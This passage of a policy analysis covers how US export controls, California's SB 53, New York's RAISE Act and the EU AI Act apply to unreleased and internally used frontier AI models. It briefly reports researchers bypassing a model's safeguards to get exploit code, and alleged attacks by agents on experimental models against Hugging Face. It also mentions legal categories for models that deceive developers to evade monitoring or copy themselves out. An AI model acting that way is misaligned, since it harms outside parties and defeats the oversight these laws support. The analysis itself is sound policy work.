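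Critics also object that the order has no criteria for choosing partners. Fenwick calls the criteria a significant competitive consideration for businesses. For example, a bank with early access to a covered model could find and fix weaknesses in its systems before its rivals could fix theirs. The government replied in its October letter that the names come from confidential customer lists. That is a reason to withhold the names, but officials could still publish the criteria.

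It is also unclear whether foreign governments can be partners, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August. The question began to matter in practice in September, when the White House asked that new models be kept from UK AISI, and Conner still listed it among the framework's open questions in October.

Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large firms that have read the rules. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer for a review because they know too little about it. Nolan reports that some open-source developers worry customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

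Many of these companies arguably don't need the framework yet. Axios' sources expect it to leave out many developers with less advanced systems. Nolan reports that some observers think the exclusion of open models could help companies catch up by reducing the regulatory obstacles they face. This argument is reasonable for a company well below the frontier, but it doesn't help a small developer whose next model might cross the threshold. That developer may have to approach the government before it can learn the terms of the review.

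Most of the proposed fixes concern openness and control. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right have urged the White House to publish the framework. Trahan co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Publication would let developers see what the government is asking for, and a civilian agency might apply the rules more openly. But neither change would by itself give Larkfield a date from which to count the 30 days. For that, the window would have to depend on something Larkfield does, such as finishing training a model or putting it to work internally.

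The administration has pursued a separate agreement that is less closely tied to release. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which centres on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to deadlines for carrying it out, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor. They are to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that control standards and board reviews are due in January. An auditor working inside a company could examine a model that the company never plans to release, but the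 agreement is nonbinding, so the company could decline to show the auditor such a model.

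## Export controls: how the US government reached models without a testing law

Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement, but ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence. The department relied on export control law, which governs the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge to foreigners. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system for products with both civilian and military uses. The law doesn't require anyone to test an AI model, but it can apply to a model that has never left its developer, because showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export.

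### Exports inside a company

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as sending an item out of the United States in any manner. An AI company that sends its model's weights from San Francisco to its London office is exporting them, even if an American opens the file. Sending the weights on from London to Paris is a re-export.

A company makes a deemed export when it releases technology or source code inside the United States to a foreign person, meaning anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

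In export controls, "release" covers letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology, and passing the technology on in speech or writing. It does not refer to launching a product. If a Brazilian engineer on a work visa opens a file of controlled weights at her desk in California, her employer has made a deemed export to Brazil, even if nobody outside the company has heard of the model.

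A deemed export needs a licence only if some other rule requires one. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote such a rule for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. The rule exempted deemed exports to the "permanent regular employees" of certain companies, so the administration had foreseen the problem of foreign staff. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that the rule also left out models with published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and has not enforced it, although BIS's regulations still contained part of the text in April 2026.

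### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. The US government and UK AISI had helped probe Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

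Amazon researchers then found a way past those safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, described this as making a cyber weapon operable. In his account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

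Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. That claim is specific enough for others to check, but the government's evidence is harder to assess. When a House committee asked in July whether BIS had done its own analysis, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong both before and after Anthropic improved them.

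Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, required Anthropic to get a licence before any export of the Mythos or Fable models, including a deemed export, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

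The letter did not order a complete shutdown, but Anthropic cut off all customers, including Americans, because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

The export controls also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company's statement that day mentions them, so from that evening it needed a licence to give them access to either model. Anthropic wrote that it was removing access "for all users", but neither of its two posts describes what it did about staff.

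Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which is quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Under this letter, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to approved organisations, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list of approved organisations included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

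The restrictions on Fable did not change, so for the next four days Anthropic could give a foreign engineer the version with fewer safeguards but needed a licence to give her the safer one. This makes little sense if officials were worried about foreign staff learning about the underlying model, so they were probably thinking mainly about customers.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July.

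### What Anthropic agreed to

According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with officials on standards and releases. Alberto, in *Fable is Back*, quotes the letter as applying the third commitment to "Mythos, Fable, and future models".

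In its own, more detailed post, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier in areas relevant to national security". The partners could test each model and its safeguards before broad release, alongside Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to set aside computing power for government research. It described these measures as a mix of existing practice and new proposals.

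As Anthropic words it, the testing commitment depends on a broad release. A future model that the company kept for its own researchers would fall outside it, and one shared with only a few partners might too. The commitments may go further than this wording, because their specific terms remain undisclosed, according to Spencer Fane.

Commerce also kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane found no criteria for doing so in the letter, and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

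### The legal authority

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first is a regulation, section 744.22(b), that lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence if BIS sees an unacceptable risk that an item could reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

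The private notice BIS sends in such cases is called an "is informed" letter. It takes effect without the public consultation a new regulation normally needs. BIS had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the tool was not new but the breadth of this order was unprecedented. The regulation concerns particular countries, while the order covered all foreigners worldwide.

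Two Democrats and two Republicans also questioned the procedure, asking in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act. Kessler later told the House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters did not require one. That may be right about the regulation, but it does not answer the signatories' question of whether Commerce could skip the process for emerging technologies.

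The larger dispute is over whether using a model over the internet is an export. A customer sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never gets the weights. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote access to cloud software as outside the rules. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over such access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked it.

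Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a comparison with ordinary software. The deemed export rule covers source code, which people can read, but excludes object code, which machines run. The exclusion applies even though skilled programmers can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code. This weakens the government's most likely reply, which is that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Rozenshtein suggests instead that an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

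The order had its strongest legal basis where it applied to Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the actual technology item itself", and according to the Harvard essay, access to them is probably a release.

A court may never decide these questions. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed much of the reason for the suit.

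### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, the White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

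OpenAI agreed and began a preview for about 20 partners on 26 June, and Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). In public, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* presented the limit as a short-term step and the surest path to a wider launch. The company objected to making the process a long-term default, arguing that it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its own arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's.

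CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public two days later (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

### Whether this amounts to licensing

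The Center for American Progress and Conner describe the result as a de facto licensing system, and HSF Kramer and Spencer Fane make similar arguments. They reason that because the government can withdraw a model after launch, developers seek its agreement beforehand, and that this agreement works as a permit.

The events of June support the premise about withdrawal, but the power has limits. A court might find that Commerce exceeded its authority over remote access. The order also applied only to foreigners, and Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on nationality. If it can identify foreign users next time, a similar order might leave Americans with access. Published software generally falls outside the export rules, so the threat of such an order is much weaker once a developer has published a model's weights.

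These legal limits matter less in practice, because an order can stop a launch even if a judge would eventually strike it down. Anthropic did not go to court, and its product was off the market for more than two weeks while it negotiated.

Whether developers seek agreement because they fear withdrawal is less certain. Both companies had been working with government testers since 2024, and OpenAI was discussing GPT-5.6 with officials before Anthropic lost its models. But in July, when Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. After that answer, a developer would be unwise to treat the order's path as purely optional.

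The White House denies that its agreement is a permit. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". This is correct about the executive order, but it is hard to reconcile with Altman's account of customer-by-customer approval, or with the emails listed in October in which officials told companies which partners could have a covered model.

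Fable's case also differs from licensing because Commerce acted against the model three days after launch, even though government testers had examined its safeguards beforehand. A licence normally comes with some assurance for its holder, published criteria and a way to contest a refusal. In June, developers faced many of the burdens of licensing without these protections.

The label is literally accurate for Fable between 12 and 30 June, because Anthropic needed a licence for every foreign user. The same was true of Mythos until 26 June, when Lutnick exempted the approved organisations and Anthropic's own staff. For GPT-5.6, the label fairly describes how officials behaved, though OpenAI was under no known legal order. It is too strong for the American system as a whole, because there is no sign that a developer well below the frontier needs permission, and officials in both cases were concerned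 with who outside the company would get the model.

### A model kept inside a company with foreign staff

Larkfield has no customers and uses its model only for its own research. If it received a letter worded like the one sent to Anthropic, the licence requirement would still apply to its foreign employees. The number affected would depend on whether the controls cover only the weights or, as Lutnick assumed in his letter, any access to the model.

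| Larkfield employee | Licence needed if only the weights are controlled? | Licence needed if access is controlled too? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen or permanent resident, working in California | No | No |
| Brazilian on a work visa in California who handles the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Brazilian on a work visa in California who only sends prompts | No | Yes |
| Canadian in a Toronto office who only sends prompts | No | Yes |

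Larkfield could comply without releasing anything, either by applying for licences for the affected staff or by confining the model to US citizens and permanent residents working in the United States. An employer can check its workers' nationality far more easily than Anthropic could check that of millions of users. Larkfield would therefore have less reason to switch the model off for everyone, and internal deployment would continue with fewer people.

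That could still be a serious loss. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government, and would make it harder to hire foreign talent. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos restrictions after two weeks, perhaps for this reason. But the exemption applied only to Anthropic, and Lutnick reserved the right to change it.

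Such a letter is less likely for an internal model than for a public one. Officials would have to learn that the model existed, and the export rules do not require Larkfield to announce it. They would also need to find an unacceptable risk that the model would reach a foreign military intelligence service, which is harder to show for a model on the company's own servers than for one open to hundreds of millions of people. They might cite the risk of theft, or the risk posed by particular employees.

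Unless Larkfield receives a letter, its foreign staff can keep working with the model, because the 2025 rule on weights is not in force in practice. Mayer Brown cautions that under a broad reading of the June order, foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure could trigger licence requirements elsewhere too. Under a narrower reading, BIS was concerned only with the models' offensive cyber abilities.

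Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic only after CAISI had tested the new safeguards and the company had made its commitments. A licence requirement would not by itself oblige Larkfield to let anyone test its unreleased model, but officials could use the same pressure to get access if Larkfield needed its foreign researchers badly enough.

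## "Deploy" and "internal use" in California and New York law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to report certain information, and the largest developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing the most serious risks. Several of these duties, unlike the federal 30-day window, apply to a model that no outsider ever uses. Neither law requires developers to submit models to government testers.

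SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the bill containing those changes on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repealed the original text and replaced it with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

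### Which models and developers the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past this threshold. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York uses the same definitions, and none of them depends on whether a model is released.

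The revenue test could exclude a company that never sells its model. Suppose Larkfield is funded by $3 billion from investors and had no revenue last year. It could train the most capable model in the world without having to publish a safety framework or send either state a summary of the risks. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the civil penalties in both laws apply only to large developers, so Larkfield would not be fined for failing to report one.

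New York's RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's SB 53 has no equivalent clause. Marrable, the large developer that programs with its unreleased model, would fall outside the RAISE Act if it developed, deployed and operated the model only in California. That could change if it opened a New York office whose engineers used the model.

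### What counts as deployment

Both states define deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving a third party the model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count. Sending a model to CAISI or UK AISI for testing is therefore not deployment.

A limited release usually counts as deployment. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, for example, received Mythos to use in defensive security work. A developer might argue that its first partners are mainly evaluating the model, and the exception for evaluation leaves some room for this because it depends on the "primary purpose" of sharing the model. Neither law defines "third party", so it is also unclear whether sharing a model with a sister company counts as deployment.

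A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, so the law imposes no waiting period. The basic report covers facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If none took part, it can comply by reporting that.

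### Duties that apply inside the company

Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

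| Duty | Who owes it | What triggers it | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Deployment | Before or at deployment | Same |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Having a frontier model, released or not | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Same |
| Review of risks and safeguards | Large developers | Deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively internally | As part of the decision | Same |
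| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Large developers | Internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | A critical safety incident, including one in internal use | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours |
| Urgent incident report | All frontier developers | An incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Same |
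| Registration | Large developers | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | None | By 1 January 2027, then at least every two years |

The safety framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering. It must also cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) links this last requirement to growing concern about AI systems that evade safety controls.

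A developer must follow its own framework, so any promise it makes there is legally binding, but the developer chooses what to promise. SB 53 requires it to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York's law requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's wording should make it easier to object to a vague framework.

The quarterly summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to an office of the Department of Financial Services in New York. Both states exempt them from public records requests. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the internal-use assessments public. According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, amendments made the assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

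Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither law specifies what the summaries must contain. They suggest disclosing which tasks a company gives its internal models, how long the models run without human direction, how many employees have access, and what share of changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews. Marrable might still comply if it left all of this out.

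The laws require a company's framework to describe how it assesses the risks of internal use. They also require a summary of "any assessment" of those risks. This wording could suggest that a company with no assessments has nothing to send, but that company would be breaking its own framework.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower than the name suggests. Unauthorised access to a model and loss of control over it count only if they result in death or bodily injury, so a thief could copy the weights of Marrable's unreleased model without triggering a report. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The last category, probably the most relevant to a model used internally, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Nobody has to be hurt, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and must happen outside a test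 designed to elicit it.

### How much internal use is "extensive"

A large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews risks and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", though neither law defines "extensively". Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) takes the requirement to mean a review before extensive use begins. This reading is sensible because a review can hardly inform a decision the company has already carried out.

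If ten Marrable researchers tried a new model for a week, that would not be extensive use, judged by the number of people and days, and Marrable could start the trial without the review. Six months of use by 2,000 Marrable programmers would be extensive on any ordinary reading.

The comparison is less clear when measured by how much work the model does. If each of the ten researchers runs 500 agents around the clock, the agents work a total of 840,000 hours in the week-long trial. If each of the 2,000 programmers runs one agent for four hours on each of 125 working days, the total is 1 million hours. The two totals are close, although the second case involves 200 times as many people.

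A model's access may matter more than how many staff use it or for how long. A model that can change the code used to train its successor could do more damage in a week than a coding assistant with few permissions could in months. The laws cover models that get around oversight, which supports considering access and autonomy as well as staff numbers, but they don't require developers to do so.

Timing is also a problem in the six-month case. If one team adopts the model and others follow, it may come into extensive use without any one decision by the company, and a review in the sixth month would come after most of the exposure. Use can become widespread before a model is finished. Anthropic's Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", according to a company statement that Charnock and colleagues quote.

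Marrable could deal with this by putting a number in its framework, such as requiring a review before more than 50 employees or 1,000 agents use a model. It would then have to keep to that number, but it could choose one so high that the review would almost never happen. An attorney general might argue that such a framework did not comply with the law, but the law sets no minimum.

The uncertainty affects only this review, because the other duties for internal use do not depend on the word "extensively". Marrable's framework, its quarterly summaries and the incident rules would therefore cover the ten researchers' trial. But the state might not hear about the trial for up to three months, when it would be long over.

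"Internal use" is also undefined. The definition of catastrophic risk lists a model's development, storage, use and deployment separately, which suggests that use differs from development. A company could therefore argue that a model still being tested is not yet in internal use and does not belong in the quarterly summaries.

### The 10^26 threshold

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. A model can therefore be among the best in the world without being a "frontier model" under California or New York law.

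Whether Kaplan's models fall outside the laws depends partly on what his figure includes. Both laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) or other material modification. The models fall outside the laws if his figure covers all of that, but if it covers only the original run, later training could have taken some of them over the threshold.

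Operations are counted cumulatively across versions of a model. Suppose Marrable uses 7 × 10^25 operations on an original training run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. If Marrable later uses another 2 × 10^25 operations to improve the same model, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26, and the new version is a frontier model. This could happen while staff are already using the model, so Marrable would have to keep a running count.

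Marrable could instead train a new model from scratch on text that the first one generated. If the training took 4 × 10^25 operations, the new model would probably fall well under the threshold, because it is not a modification of the first model and the laws do not mention the computing power used to generate training data. The new model might be nearly as capable as the first.

A company can be a large frontier developer and still have models that the laws do not cover. Kaplan wrote about most, but not all, of Anthropic's 2026 models. A single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, but the transparency report, internal-use summaries and incident reports are required only for frontier models. If Marrable's best model is below the threshold, Marrable can use it throughout the company and leave it out of its filings.

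California's whistleblower protections are an exception. They cover employees of frontier developers who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. For these protections, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include risks from any foundation model, its term for a general-purpose model of any size. If Marrable had trained a model above the threshold, it could not lawfully punish such an employee for telling the attorney general about a serious danger from a model below it. The employee's report may be the only way the state would hear about the smaller model.

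Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* anticipated the problem, arguing that a fixed threshold will miss new models that are as powerful as older ones but need less computing power, while still catching older, inefficient ones. It says efficiency usually doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would take half as many by January 2027.

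A computing threshold still has practical advantages. A company can work out before training whether a model will exceed the threshold, but it can't know exactly what the model will be able to do. A threshold based on capabilities would need an agreed test, and somebody would have to run it on models that are still secret.

Outsiders can't easily check either kind of threshold. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models had typically been too high, so a state that relied on them could have wrongly treated some models as covered. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders could verify them. The legislature would have to adopt any changes.

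### Compliance and enforcement so far

SB 53 partly turned existing practice into law. According to its findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all reported consistently. The summaries of internal-use risk that the law requires are new and confidential, so the public cannot judge how well companies comply with this part of it.

California's main legal action over unreleased models cites other laws. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state began investigating after the attack, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), and sued the company on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced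 models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while experimenting with models, and that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI may contest these allegations.

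The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws. SB 53 could still matter, because a claim under the unfair competition law can rest on a breach of another statute. But the attack may not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53. If it injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage, it would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The case suggests that a state may do better with a broad older law than with one written for frontier models, at least once an internal model has harmed someone outside the company.

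The penalties under the newer laws are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only each state's attorney general can sue for them. A company that misses several quarterly summaries might face a separate penalty for each.

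New York is still preparing to enforce its law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November and that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit a week later. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current registration. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the state's costs.

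New York's registration requirement is the closest either law comes to requiring permission for internal use, but it is a weak form of permission, because a company registers its name, offices, main owners and contacts and does not have to describe its models. Registration gives New York a list of companies it can ask about unreleased models. The state will publish this list without the contact details. It can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could eventually ask for more information about internal use.

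The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation shares Kwon and Casper's concern about verification. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is more convincing for public models, which outsiders can compare with a company's reports, than for internal ones.

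In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a new system for independent safety audits of AI models and to explore further requirements for the most advanced developers, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard". StateScoop overstates the order's effect by describing it as banning states from enforcing their AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days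 later.

The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, would override both laws and authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget. In June, a coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress to reject it. StateScoop reported in mid-November that it was still a discussion draft.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If Marrable built a secret model for the military under a contract that barred it from telling anyone about the model's use, it might not have to send California a summary of the risks. Both states can also let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's, but New York would still require a copy of each report.

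## "Placing on the market" and "putting into service" in EU law

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and one of these duties can apply before training starts. Unlike the laws in California and New York, the Act does not mention a developer's internal use of such a model in its articles. Whether the Act covers that use depends on two terms from EU product law. A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of business, whether or not it charges for it. It puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for first use by a customer, or for its own use in the EU.

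The Act applies "placing on the market" to both models and systems, but "putting into service" only to systems. A system is a model plus the other parts that make it usable, such as an interface. Most of the dispute over internal use comes from the difference in what the two terms cover.

Placing a model on the market does not require a public release. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list copying a model onto a customer's own servers as one example. A limited release like that of Claude Mythos Preview would therefore probably count if a partner received the model in the EU. Dunmere, the hypothetical company that shares its model only with trusted partners, could avoid this by clearly excluding any distribution or use in the EU. If an American partner still built the model into a product and sold it there, the partner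 would take on the model developer's duties.

### What the Act asks of the most capable models

The strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The Commission can also designate a less heavily trained model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. The Act has no revenue test, so Larkfield would not be exempt from these rules because its money comes from investors, as it is from most of California's.

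The EU's lower threshold closes some of the gaps in the state laws. Marrable's first model, trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, falls just short of California's threshold for a frontier model but is nine times over the EU's. The second model, which Marrable trained from scratch on the first one's output with 4 × 10^25 operations, is also well over the EU threshold. Unlike the state laws, the EU guidelines count the computing power used to generate private training data, but they do not count the power used to train the model that generated it.

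A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model passes the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the total training compute before the main training run. Suppose that on 1 February 2027 Marrable settles its plans for a run of 5 × 10^25 operations, to start on 1 March, with a European launch on 1 September. Its notification is due by 15 February, two weeks before training starts and more than six months before launch.

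The notification mainly gives the estimate and explains how the developer reached it. Marrable can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. Marrable can't argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to meet the duties, not as grounds for exemption.

The Act sets out the other duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice fills in the detail. Independent experts wrote the Code, and companies choose whether to sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). A developer that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code deadlines below come from the July 2025 version.

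| Duty | When it falls due |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that the model will pass it |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Continuously from the start of the main training run, with fuller assessments before key decisions |
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | As part of the risk assessment; under the Code, before the model goes on the market |
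| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model | Under the Code, before the model goes on the market, with exceptions |
| Send a model report to the AI Office | Under the Code, before the model goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases |
| Report serious incidents | Without undue delay; under the Code, within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In the model report, the developer explains to the AI Office how it assessed the risks, what it found and why it considers the risks acceptable. A signatory does not have to use outside evaluators if its model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter for a while, because the Commission describes the field of outside evaluators as still developing.

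Incident reporting covers more in the EU than in California. The Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents, including the theft of a model's weights and a model copying itself to systems outside the company. Under the Code, a developer has five days to report either of these. If the Act covers Marrable's model, Marrable would have to report the theft of the model's weights even if nobody was hurt.

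Marrable doesn't need the AI Office's permission to launch its model. It can launch once it has sent its report, without waiting for a reply. The Act is stricter about high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants. According to the European Commission, providers of these systems must complete a conformity assessment before selling or using them, and in some cases an independent body must carry it out. The Act has no equivalent requirement for general-purpose models. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but they make that judgement themselves.

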